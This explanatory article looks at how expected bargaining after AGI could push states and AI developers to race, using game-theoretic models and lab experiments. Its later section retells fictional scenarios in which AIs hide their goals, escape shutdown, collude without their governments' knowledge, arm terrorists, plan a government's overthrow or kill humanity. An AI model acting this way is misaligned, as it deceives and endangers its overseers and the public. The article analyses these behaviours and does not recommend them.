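# Anticipated bargaining after AGI as a motive for states and AI developers to race for capacity

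## What a settlement between advanced AI systems would be

A post-AGI settlement is an agreement that divides resources or influence among powerful parties after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. No such agreement exists yet. Researchers discuss the idea because AGI may lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work), which could bring enormous new resources within reach, including the energy and matter of other star systems. If several parties come through that transition strong enough to hurt one another, they can fight over the new resources or agree on how to divide them.

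The prospect of a settlement matters before AGI arrives because parties can prepare for the talks. A government that expects the stronger side to get the larger share has a reason to start building its strength early, since chips, data centres, weapons and factories take years to build. The expectation of a peaceful division could therefore be one reason states and AI companies race today.

### Why rivals might deal instead of fight

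The best-known picture of such a deal comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *The Hour I First Believed*, a speculative post mostly about cooperation between minds in different possible worlds, imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. The two AIs meet between the galaxies. Either could attack, but the attacker might lose everything, and even a winner would have used resources on weapons that it could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might also be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and nobody knows how much damage a losing superintelligence could do before it was defeated.

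Both AIs can also predict how the war would go, so they have little reason to fight it. Suppose they agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40 per cent. They can then rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. A merger in agreed proportions is called a values handshake. Alexander thinks it is better than a treaty that splits the universe between them, because some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks, and a merged AI can put each to its best use without trading. The merged AI also presents a single front to outsiders.

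*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a short message to a mailing list, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, and pay for haggling and contract enforcement, or merge, and keep paying to monitor managers and staff whose interests differ from the firm's. Two AIs could merge without this continual monitoring. They would build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (the scores each gives to possible outcomes), check once that it does so, and hand over all their assets to it. Dai suspected that any society of AIs might end up merging into one for this reason. The argument relies on a guess that verifying a new AI during its construction is much easier than verifying one that already exists.

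Apart from the merging, this is a familiar point about states. War destroys things, so two sides that could foresee its result would both do better to accept a similar result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fail to find such a deal, and much later work on war starts from that question.

### Dividing 100 units

In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over 100 units. Either can instead start a war, in which each side loses 20 units and has an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 30 units to each side (half of 100, less 20), so every peaceful division from 31-69 to 69-31 leaves both better off than fighting.

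In general, suppose that side A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would cause A and B losses equal to fractions *c* and *d* of the prize. A prefers a deal to war if its share is above *p* − *c*, and B prefers one if A's share is below *p* + *d*. The gap between those limits is *c* + *d*, so some acceptable deal exists whenever war would cause either side a loss. This assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk, the range of acceptable deals is wider.

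The disagreement point is what each side would get without an agreement, here 30 units each. The surplus is what the two sides gain together by agreeing, here the 40 units that the war would have destroyed.

Now suppose that A arms until its chance of winning is 60 per cent. War becomes worth 40 units to A and 20 to B, and the surplus is still 40. If they split the surplus equally, a common bargaining rule, A ends up with 60 units and B with 40. This is Alexander's ratio again, and arming has moved 10 units from B to A without any fighting. The result is a strength-tracking settlement, in which the stronger side gets a larger share. In a threat-independent settlement, such as a fixed 50-50 split, the shares do not depend on what a side could seize or destroy.

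| A's chance of winning a war | Disagreement point (A, B) | Strength-tracking settlement (surplus halved) | Threat-independent settlement (fixed 50-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30, 30 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| 60% | 40, 20 | 60-40 | 50-50 |
| 80% | 60, 0 | 80-20 | 50-50, but A would do better in a war |

As the last row shows, threats can be ignored only until A's chance of winning passes 70 per cent, when war becomes worth more to A than the 50 units on offer. Below that, the cost of war does not determine which division the parties will choose. A can hope for anything between 30 and 70 units with even odds, and between 40 and 80 with 60-40 odds in its favour, so an equal split is possible in both cases. Concluding that A gets more because it is stronger therefore requires a further assumption about how people or AIs actually bargain, and some rules of division reward strength less than halving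 the surplus does.

Bargaining can also fail. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at 80 units, and no division of 100 gives both 80. Fearon traces such failures between rational states to two main causes. States have private information about their own strength and good reasons to bluff about it, so talking may not bring their estimates together. A state may also be unable to credibly promise that it will keep to the terms later, when breaking them would benefit it. Alexander's two AIs have neither problem because the story stipulates that they agree on the odds and trust each other to carry out the merger, whereas real parties would have to establish that agreement and trust themselves.

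### Who would bargain, and when nobody would have to

The parties to a settlement can include states and companies as well as AIs with odd goals. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including diplomacy between national AGI projects and talks about the rules for settling space. AI systems might also bargain over how to share compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) or what goals to give a successor that they train jointly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) concentrates on the United States and China but extends the reasoning to companies, coalitions and other states. AI Futures Project's near-future story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) includes more than one type of party, with three AI systems dividing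 space between them 50-25-25 while governments sign a public arms control treaty.

The kind of deal depends partly on the parties. Governments and companies cannot average their utility functions, so they would need treaties or contracts and a way to enforce them. An AI that people still control may be in a similar position. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI built to let a human shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this feature. The values handshake is best read as the limiting case, in which enforcement takes no resources, and most settlements that involve humans would fall well short of it.

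This account assumes that no party has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose terms on everyone else. A party with that lead would not need to bargain. In the 100-unit example, A would be sure to win a war and would lose nothing by fighting it. A's fallback would then be worth 100 units and B's would be worth zero, leaving no surplus to divide.

Much of the case for racing rests on the expectation that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes such a race but agrees that the case for it depends on this advantage. A race needs a finishing line (there is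 no GDP race, as the paper puts it), and coming second is much less frightening if the winner cannot dictate terms.

If the sides expect to bargain later and shares follow strength, a side can gain from building faster even if there is no finish line, because each addition to its strength brings a slightly larger share. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever get a decisive strategic advantage could therefore still see a reason to race.

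Which of the two futures is more likely may depend on how fast the transition to superintelligence is. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that a sufficiently fast transition would lead to American dominance, while one lasting decades would give China, and middle powers that band together, chances to improve their positions.

### The argument and the proposed remedy

The claim that anticipated bargaining feeds the present race depends on four premises.

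1. After AGI there will be a settlement among several powerful parties, and not a conquest by one of them.
2. The terms of the settlement will follow strength.
3. Strength at that time will depend on capacity built now, such as compute, weapons, territory, industry and supply chains.
4. States and developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) foresee this and act on it.

If all four premises hold, expecting a settlement gives each side a motive for build-up, meaning spending on capacity to improve its position beforehand. The premises do not need to be certain. A government that thinks a settlement is only fairly likely still has some motive to build up, and the capacity would be useful even if talks never happened.

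Forethought gives a version of the second premise, that once the parties learn where they stand after an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement), outcomes will depend more on threats and outside options than on everyone's welfare. The third and fourth premises appear in a Forethought newsletter that advises the middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible during the intelligence explosion, then use it to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This advice shows that the reasoning comes naturally to people who think about the subject, but it doesn't establish whether governments and company boards reason the same way.

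This motive is also hard to check from the outside, because a new data centre can serve a later bargain, a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, ordinary national defence, or next year's revenue. A race is therefore weak evidence for the fourth premise. Better evidence would show that the people paying for the capacity have a later division in mind, or that they build things that make sense mainly as bargaining strength.

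The proposed remedy targets the second premise. If the parties commit now to a threat-independent settlement, and everyone believes the commitment, then more power to seize or destroy would not get a party better terms. At best, this would remove one of several motives to build capacity.

The main reason to sign a settlement is that nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) holds that the United States and China would both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. In a similar example from Forethought, two powers hold 10 units each and have equal chances of a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each power values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth no more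 to it than a certain 100 units, whereas an even split would give it 5,000. The result depends heavily on that assumption about what states want, and a leadership that valued every additional unit equally would be indifferent between the gamble and the split.

The same uncertainty explains the hurry to reach an agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that once one side has built superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

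A division fixed early can still reflect the parties' relative strength. If two governments negotiate a split this year, their current strength will probably affect the shares, but later build-up no longer will. That benefit can be lost if the deal has an end date. Forethought considers agreements that cover only the next 20 years or so, which would be easier to sign, but warns that parties who see the expiry coming may race for the best position in the next round and cause the original deal to collapse.

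## How an expected settlement becomes a reason to build up first

If a side expects strength to set the terms of a settlement, how much capacity it chooses to build depends on how much its rivals are building and how far an extra unit would shift the terms. A small model shows how these two factors combine.

### A model of the build-up

Two equally placed sides, A and B, will one day divide a prize worth *V*. Before they talk, A spends *a* on capacity and B spends *b*, and neither can get the money back. A's share of the prize is then

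*m* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) + (1 − *m*)/2

and B gets the rest. The number *m*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight that the settlement gives to strength. If *m* is 1, the whole prize follows capacity, and a side with three quarters of the total capacity gets three quarters of the prize. If *m* is 0, the settlement is threat-independent and each side gets half whatever it has built. At 0.2, a fifth of the prize follows capacity and the two sides split the rest evenly.

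A chooses *a* to maximize *V* times its share, minus *a*. One more unit of spending gains it *mVb*/(*a* + *b*)² units of the prize, so A keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. B does the same. Because the two sides are equal, they spend the same amount, and setting *b* = *a* reduces the condition to *mV*/(4*a*) = 1. Each side therefore spends *mV*/4.

With a prize of 100 units and *m* = 1, each side spends 25 units. They don't stop sooner because each would still gain by spending more. If both have spent only 10, for example, an eleventh unit would gain A about 2.4 units of the prize, and B has the same incentive. Once both have spent 25, spending another unit would gain either side slightly less than one unit. They then divide the prize 50-50, as they would have if neither had spent anything.

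| Weight of strength (*m*) | Each side spends | Each side's net gain | Net gain of a side that stops spending while the other continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The last column shows why neither side can quit the race on its own. When the split depends entirely on strength, a side that stops building loses its whole share. When strength has a weight of 0.2, that side loses only 5 units. A smaller weight therefore makes stopping less dangerous and also reduces the resources both sides put into the race.

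The fixed part of the settlement does not have to be an even split. If the sides divided it 70-30, each would still spend *mV*/4, because building doesn't change that part. The sides can therefore reach a lopsided settlement without racing, or spend heavily on a race that ends at exactly 50-50. A weight of 0.2 could also mean that both sides expect a promised even split to fail one time in five, with strength then deciding everything.

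Total spending on the race rises with the number of parties. If *n* equal sides divide a prize worth *V* entirely according to relative strength, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of 100 units, two sides waste 50 in total, three waste about 67 and five waste 80, although each side in the larger groups spends less than it would against a single rival.

Capacity that a side built for other reasons also counts. If A and B each already own data centres worth 20 units, built to serve customers, each needs to add only 5 to reach 25. If they already own 30, the settlement gives them no reason to add anything. The motive can therefore be real and still explain little of what a company or government builds, if it would have built most of it anyway for ordinary business or defence.

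In a recent model of AI companies, developers likewise put more compute into research when a head start counts for more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to put into making its models more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each developer then puts half of its compute into this research, and the period lasts 18 months. If a head start counts for half as much, the research share falls to 8 per cent and the period lengthens to about 29 months. If it counts for nothing,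 the period lasts 55 months.

The commercial prize goes to a single winner, but each developer's payoff rises linearly with its chance of winning. The results would therefore be the same if the three developers divided the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. The baseline weight is an assumption, since Gan chose it to make the developers race at a speed taken from a published scenario. The model shows how strongly speed could respond to the weight, but it does not estimate the weight in the real industry.

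It also includes a danger that the simpler model leaves out. A developer that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself, but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Without the contest for the prize, the developers would put 0.33 per cent of their compute into capability research. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would put in 3.1 per cent. When they compete and count only a third of the danger, they put in 50 per cent. A bargaining motive that looks modest by itself could therefore do much more damage where part of the harm from racing falls on others.

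### Expecting a deal instead of a fight

Whether the prospect of a settlement adds to the race depends on what the sides would otherwise expect. If they would otherwise expect a fixed split, the prospect of a settlement that depends on their strength raises spending in the model from 0 to 25. If they would otherwise expect a fight, the effect is less clear.

Suppose A's chance of winning a fight is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the winner takes the whole prize. If A is risk-neutral, it values an even chance of 100 units as much as a certain 50. A therefore spends 25 whether the fraction is its chance of getting everything or its share of a peaceful division. A risk-neutral government that stopped expecting war and started expecting a settlement with shares equal to each side's chance of winning would keep building at the same rate.

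Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, derived the same equivalence and tested it in a laboratory. Participants competed for a prize of 100 tokens. In one contest, more effort raised a participant's chance of winning the whole prize, and in another the experimenters divided the prize in proportion to performance. The predicted effort was the same in both: 34.6 or 31.1, depending on how much luck affected performance. (These numbers are not comparable with the 25 above because the experiment used a different formula for the cost of effort.) Participants typically put in more effort than predicted under both rules, but less when they shared the prize than when one person won it all. Part of the reason seems to be that people enjoy winning, which matters less when everyone gets something.

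The experiment also included a contest that the best performer always won. Predicted effort was much higher there, at 70.7 or 50, and participants did work hardest in it. A race for a decisive strategic advantage would resemble this contest if a small lead were enough to secure the advantage. Leaders who believe they are in such a race should slow down if they come to expect a settlement in which a small lead brings only a slightly larger share. If victory depends on luck as well as strength, the difference in effort between the race and the settlement is smaller and may vanish.

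There is also an effect in the other direction, because a peaceful settlement leaves more to divide. Suppose that a fight would destroy 40 per cent of the prize. The winner would get 60 units, and each side would spend 15 preparing for the fight. If the two sides instead expect to divide all 100 units at the same odds, each spends 25. (The effect disappears if war costs each side a fixed amount whoever wins, as in Fearon's example, because such a cost doesn't alter what an extra unit of strength brings in.)

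Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, found a more troubling version of this effect. In their model, two states first decide in secret whether to arm. They then bargain over a prize that a war would shrink, and go to war if their demands are incompatible. When arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the best outcome they can reach without talks is that two weak states split the prize evenly, a strong state gets more than a weak one, and two strong states fight. The risk of meeting another strong state discourages states from arming.

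Peace talks let two strong states learn each other's strength and sometimes settle. For any given level of arms, this makes war less likely. But it also makes arming safer, so more states arm, and in the model the total chance of war ends up higher than it was without talks. This is because, if war became rarer while more states were armed, each armed state would face less danger than before, and states would keep arming until the danger again outweighed the gain.

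The result depends on secrecy and on a real chance of war between strong states, so it would not hold if each side could count the other's chips and weapons. But some important capacity may be hard to count, and Forethought warns that a power might secretly amass the technologies for a decisive advantage.

The way the sides reach a deal also affects how much they arm. Meirowitz and colleagues study a mediator who hears each state privately and proposes terms but cannot enforce them. The mediator sometimes keeps a strong state from learning that its rival is weak, so the strong state accepts less than it could have demanded. That reduces the benefit of being strong. This kind of mediation prevents more wars than direct talks do and doesn't produce the extra arming.

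### When the sides dislike risk

Few governments are likely to be risk-neutral when they could lose nearly everything. To a side that dislikes risk, a guaranteed share of the prize is worth more than a proportionate chance of winning all of it, sometimes much more.

In Forethought's example of two rival powers, the winner of a fight ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each side's utility from *r* units is log₁₀ *r*, so victory is worth 4, defeat is worth 0, and a side with probability *p* of winning expects a utility of 4*p*. That side would value a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units just as highly as the fight. This amount, its certainty equivalent, is 100 units at even odds and about 251 with a 60 per cent chance of winning.

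Forethought does not ask how much each power would gain by improving its odds beforehand, but the paper's assumptions are enough to calculate this. Starting from even odds, the answer depends on what the two powers expect to happen:

- **A fight.** Utility rises by 4 per unit of extra winning probability, or 0.04 for each percentage point.
- **A deal with shares equal to the odds.** A side gets 10,000*p* units, which has a utility of 4 + log₁₀ *p*. At even odds this rises by about 0.87 per unit of probability.
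- **A deal that splits the surplus evenly.** Each side gets its certainty equivalent plus half of whatever remains of the 10,000 units. Utility now rises by only about 0.08 per unit of probability.

Under the last rule, improving a side's odds from 50 to 60 per cent raises its share from 5,000 units to about 5,106, and odds of 90 per cent would raise it to only about 6,989. At middling odds, the certainty equivalents are so small that nearly all of the 10,000 units count as surplus, and strength has no effect on how the sides split the surplus.

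The motive to build up is strongest when the sides expect to fight, because greater strength makes a side less likely to end up with a single unit. Under either deal, each side already expects thousands of units, so greater strength only adds to a large holding.

Each power in the example holds 10 units today. Suppose one of them considers spending a single unit on weapons and values today's resources on the same logarithmic scale. Spending the unit lowers its utility by about 0.046. If it expects a fight, the weapons are worth buying only if they raise its odds of winning from 50 per cent to at least 51.1. The threshold rises to 55.6 per cent if it expects shares equal to the odds, and to about 76 per cent if it expects an even split of the surplus. Few weapons that cost a tenth of a country's resources would raise its odds that far against an equal rival.

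On these assumptions, two evenly matched powers should race less if they expect a settlement than if they expect a fight. This weakens the simplest version of the argument that anticipated bargaining drives the race. Expecting a settlement would still make them build more than they would if the split were fixed, but it reduces racing if war is the realistic alternative.

A larger prize widens the gap between the two cases. If the winner stood to get 10 billion units instead of 10,000, the motive to build up for a fight would rise from 4 to 10. With shares equal to the odds, the motive would stay at 0.87, because a given increase in a party's share raises its holdings by the same proportion whatever the size of the prize. The vast resources of space might therefore greatly strengthen the motive to prepare for a fight while hardly affecting preparations for a division.

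Economists have found similar patterns in contests where companies lobby for a share of something valuable. In *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, Long and Vousden (1987) showed that sufficiently risk-averse contestants spend less when the prize is larger. In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2017) found that when the value of the shared prize is uncertain, contestants generally put in less effort the more risk-averse they are.

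This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the logarithmic scale, since a risk-neutral leadership would have the same motive in both cases. The second is that each side pays for its build-up now, at the same cost to itself whatever happens later. If payment were due after the fight, a loser with 1 unit left could hardly pay, and fear of that would discourage building. Gan makes the related point that risk attitudes can raise or lower effort depending on liability, which is roughly whether losers still have to bear the cost.

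### Sides that cannot win

The calming effect depends on the two powers being evenly matched. The same calculation gives a very different result for a side that is far behind.

| Odds of winning a fight | Motive if the side expects a fight | Motive if shares equal the odds | Motive if the surplus is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
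| 5% | 4 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

This comparison again measures utility gained per unit of extra winning probability, calculated from Forethought's assumptions. A side whose odds of winning are below about 11 per cent has more reason to build if it expects a settlement with shares equal to the odds than if it expects a fight. For example, raising its odds from 5 to 6 per cent would increase its holding in a settlement by a fifth, from 500 to 600 units. If it expected a fight, the same improvement would raise its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed holding it would value as much as the gamble) by only about a tenth, from roughly 1.6 to 1.7 units, and it would still most likely end up with almost nothing.

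The leader in the table has less reason to build if it expects either kind of deal than if it expects a fight, while a side with a 5 per cent chance of winning has about twice as much.

A side can have a reason to build even when it has no chance of winning a war. Suppose again that the prize is 100 units, and that A would certainly win a war but lose 20 units in the process. A's disagreement point is 80 and B's is zero. If they split the surplus of 20 evenly, B gets 10. Now suppose B builds enough weapons to double A's losses, though B would still certainly be defeated. A's disagreement point falls to 60, the surplus rises to 40, and B's share doubles to 20. If A could win without any loss, B would get nothing, so this motive lasts only as long as the weaker side can still do some harm.

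A middle power or a second-tier developer may well be in B's position. It has little reason to enter a race that only the United States, China or a leading company could win, and might sensibly spend its money elsewhere. Once it expects a settlement in which a little strength brings a small share, it has a reason to build capacity. Total spending rises with the number of sides, so an expected settlement could make the race larger by drawing in new participants, even while it gives the leaders less reason to hurry.

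The standard theory of contests supports this. When the strongest contestant is sure to win, only that contestant can expect to gain, and the others do better by staying out if they have any worthwhile alternative. In a contest for shares, weaker contestants can gain as well. Suppose that each unit of capacity costs A 1 and B 3, and that a prize worth 100 is divided in proportion to capacity. A buys 18.75 units and B buys 6.25. B therefore spends 18.75 and receives a quarter of the prize, worth 25, for a net gain of 6.25.

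In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) tested whether people behave like this. They asked students at Purdue University to add up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes. In the main part, 69 students could take a safe 40 cents per correct sum or enter a contest for 20 dollars. Before choosing, each student saw how well three opponents had done at the same task. In some rounds the best of the four took all 20 dollars, and in others the four divided it in proportion to their correct answers.

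More students entered when the prize was shared, and the total number of correct answers was higher. The difference came from the weaker students, who tended to stay out of the winner-take-all contest when they faced a strong opponent. The stronger students performed about equally well under both rules. Adding numbers for 20 dollars is very different from building data centres or missiles, and governments have reasons to arm that no student had. But the students also had to decide whether to compete against someone visibly better, which is the decision that matters here.

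### Whether AIs could skip the arms race

One objection to this argument is that advanced AIs could calculate how an arms race would end and agree on that result immediately, without running the race. In the example with unequal costs, A and B can both foresee a 75-25 division after each has spent 18.75 units. If they agree to that division at the start, A keeps 75 units instead of 56.25 and B keeps 25 instead of 6.25. Likewise, an AI that could build a weapon to destroy half of what its rival values might get better terms without building it, since the rival would know that it could. On this view, sufficiently capable bargainers would avoid arms races for the same reason they would avoid wars, because both are wasteful.

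Once the AIs have met, neither has much to gain from building more weapons if they can inspect each other and make binding commitments.

However, the result of the imaginary arms race depends on what each AI has when the calculation begins. An AI that controls ten times as many chips, power stations and factories as its rival would arm faster and win, so it would get better terms. Whoever built that capacity earlier has therefore improved their side's terms, even though the arms race never takes place. Today's governments and companies pay for this build-up before the AIs meet, and they have no way yet to make the kind of agreement that the objection assumes.

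In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002), two sides dispute a piece of land, and each can employ its people to make guns or to produce goods. They first choose how many guns to make, and they cannot reverse that choice or sign an enforceable contract about it. Then they negotiate over the land.

Extra land is worth less to a side that already has a lot, so each side would rather take a share equal to its chance of winning than fight for the whole territory. The model therefore assumes that they settle peacefully. They still buy guns, because the number each side has affects the terms, and making guns takes workers away from producing useful things. How many guns they buy depends on the rule for dividing the land.

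A defender of the objection could answer that the sides should negotiate sooner. If they can forecast an arms race, they can also forecast the build-up before it and agree today on the shares that the build-up would produce. This would remove the motive to build up first, provided that both sides could verify the agreement and trust it to hold. It is close to committing early to a threat-independent settlement, except that the shares would depend on each side's predicted strength.

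Each side could manipulate predictions of its strength, though. Before such a deal, a country or company would want to look as if it was about to build a lot of capacity. Announcements are easy to make and rivals would discount them, so a side that wanted to be believed might have to secure land, sign electricity contracts and start construction. It would then be building some capacity to prove that it could build the rest.

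Hidden capacity is even harder to reflect in a settlement. In the model of Meirowitz and colleagues, states arm in secret. An outcome in which nobody arms is unstable, because each state could then arm unseen and exploit the other. States also cannot arm and reliably keep the peace, because each would secretly avoid the expense of arming. A state would have to reveal a secret weapon to get better terms for it, and some weapons lose most of their value when revealed. For example, a government that has found a flaw in its rival's computer systems cannot demonstrate it without helping the rival fix it. The government may prefer to keep the flaw secret and hold out for better terms, so the rival has to guess at the government's strength while bargaining.

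## Whether strength would set the terms, and which kinds of strength

Two published scenarios describe deals between AIs in enough detail to show who gets what. The stronger side takes most of space in one and settles for a quarter of it in the other. Both are fictional, so neither is evidence of what will happen, but their writers had to give reasons for the shares, and readers can check those reasons.

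### Two imagined deals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecast as a story with two endings. In one, the United States slows down to make its AI safer. The fictional American company OpenBrain then has Safer-4, an AI that serves its overseers faithfully, while China has DeepCent-2, which secretly cares only about gathering power and doing research that interests it. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as its Chinese rival because the American government has moved most of the other leading American companies' compute to OpenBrain.

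In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, and the two divide space. Safer-4 gets most of it because Safer-4 and its American partners are more powerful. The two AIs set the exact shares by something close to a game-theoretic calculation, with little haggling. DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few more per cent of space.

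Each side's strength sets the terms of this settlement, but the Americans did not build up theirs to get better terms. The president hopes to win outright, and thinks he can probably still make a deal if China goes to war.

The other ending contains a values handshake. Both countries fill up with AI-designed weapons and with factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their AIs then propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will look after Americans and Chinese alike, but it combines the goals of the two AIs, which did not want to fight each other, and it later kills almost everyone.

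In the 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, two AIs with little chance of taking over the world still get most of space in a deal. Agent-4, an American AI that has escaped being shut down, works with China's Deep-2. Both are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their developers intended. They control drones and missiles in several countries and are helping terrorist groups make viruses. Even so, they put their chance of taking over the world at only about 10 per cent, and expect it to fall as the Americans use their larger stock of compute to improve their own AI, Elara-3. They offer Elara-3 the Earth and 25 per cent of space, keeping the other 75 per cent for themselves, and Elara-3 accepts.

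The misaligned AIs get so much because they can do great harm and care little about the consequences. A war would kill huge numbers of people, which matters to Elara-3 and not to them. Elara-3 is also risk-averse, like the humans it represents, and prefers a small certain share to a chance of losing everything. The misaligned AIs expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, so they are more willing to gamble. They divide their winnings between themselves by ordinary strength. Deep-2 takes twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of a more powerful government.

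Forethought's logarithmic scale gives a rough check on whether Elara-3 should have accepted the deal. Suppose Elara-3 has a 90 per cent chance of winning 10,000 units and would otherwise be left with 1. It would value that gamble as much as a certain 3,981 units, so it should refuse an offer of 2,500 unless the war would do so much damage that victory was worth less than about 6,000. Risk aversion of this kind is therefore not enough to explain the deal. The threat of destruction has to explain much of it, although the calculation leaves out the fact that Elara-3 also keeps the Earth.

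Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, had doubts about the outcome. In comments published with it, he wrote that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. He took the story seriously partly because similar sequences of crisis and treaty occur quite often in the project's tabletop exercises.

In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen agrees that a much weaker AI could still do catastrophic harm, for example by getting China to bomb American data centres. But he doubts that a weaker and a stronger AI could build a successor together. The weaker one could not tell whether the stronger was deceiving it about the design, and might demand more compensation for that risk than the stronger was willing to give. He suggests a lottery instead. If, without a deal, there were a 50 per cent chance that both AIs would be destroyed, a 40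 per cent chance that the stronger would win and a 10 per cent chance that the weaker would, they could agree to delete one of themselves at random, with the stronger surviving 80 per cent of the time.

The lottery doubles each AI's chance of survival. But splitting the surplus equally would give the stronger AI a 65 per cent chance and the weaker one 35 per cent. Both rules start from the same balance of strength and avoid the same destruction, so strength alone does not determine which one the AIs should use.

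A lottery may at least help rivals avoid a fight. In an experiment that Sheremeta helped to run, giving people a random device for settling disputes reduced conflict even between very unequal opponents. The AIs would still need a way to make sure the loser was deleted.

### Commitments and rival ideas of fairness

In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, what the two sides commit to before the talks can matter as much as their strength. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, first choose the procedures they will use to bargain over a resource. Once each knows the other's procedure, it states a demand and says what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent and Bob 70 per cent, each does what it said it would do, which may be to fight.

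During the first phase, an AI can bind itself, for example by committing never to accept less than half. The commitment can also be conditional. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he refuses. She can also cut herself off from news of Bob's commitments, because he gains nothing by committing early to a high demand if she cannot learn about it in time to give way. But Bob can do the same, and then both may blindly commit to demands that clash.

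The 100-unit example shows how much this could change the terms. Suppose that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would be worth 40 units to A and 20 to B. If B commits first to accepting no less than 55, A does better to take the remaining 45 than to fight, so the weaker side gets the larger share. If A commits first to accepting no less than 70, B should take the remaining 30. If they make these commitments at the same time, they fight and destroy 40 units.

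Arming still helps in this example because it raises the minimum a side will accept. But within the limits set by each side's minimum, the advantage goes to whoever can first make a firm demand and prove that it is firm. A side preparing for such talks might gain more from investing in ways to prove its commitments than from investing in missiles. DiGiovanni's examples of such methods include interpretability tools, which let people or other AIs inspect how an AI works.

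DiGiovanni models only two AIs and leaves out their developers' choices. The model does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium, in which each AI's choice is the best reply to the other's, but it does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Governments can rarely prove that they will carry out a threat, so the model fits states less well than it fits AIs that can inspect each other.

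Two sides can also fail to agree when both are trying to be fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) trained simple AI agents separately and then made them play together. In one game, a red agent and a blue agent moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which gave the highest total reward but benefited one agent more than the other. Each could also collect some coins of its own colour without the other's help.

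An agent trained to maximise the total always took the shared coins. One trained to take inequality into account allowed for the disadvantaged player sometimes taking its own coins. When the two kinds played together, agents sometimes treated behaviour that was fair under the other's principle as cheating and punished it. Pairs trained separately on the same principle did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs trained on different principles did much worse.

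Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could accept several principles and switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents cooperated much better, and coordination failed only when the two had no acceptable principle in common. But an agent willing to follow either principle ended up following whichever one its partner insisted on.

These agents were tiny by current standards, and they knew each other's rewards exactly. A modern AI might resolve the same misunderstanding by talking. Still, the advantage of being stubborn doesn't depend on the agents' size, and it gives a party another way to get better terms without becoming stronger.

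### An experiment with unequal fighters

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) tested how people divide a prize when one of them would have the advantage in a fight. In the main part of the experiment, 288 people recruited from universities in Munich played 30 rounds, changing partners at random. Each pair bargained over 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If they failed to agree, they fought by buying units of effort, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total effort.

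In nearly equal pairs, each unit of effort took 4 points from the stronger player and 5 from the weaker. In very unequal pairs, it took 2 from the stronger and 7 from the weaker.

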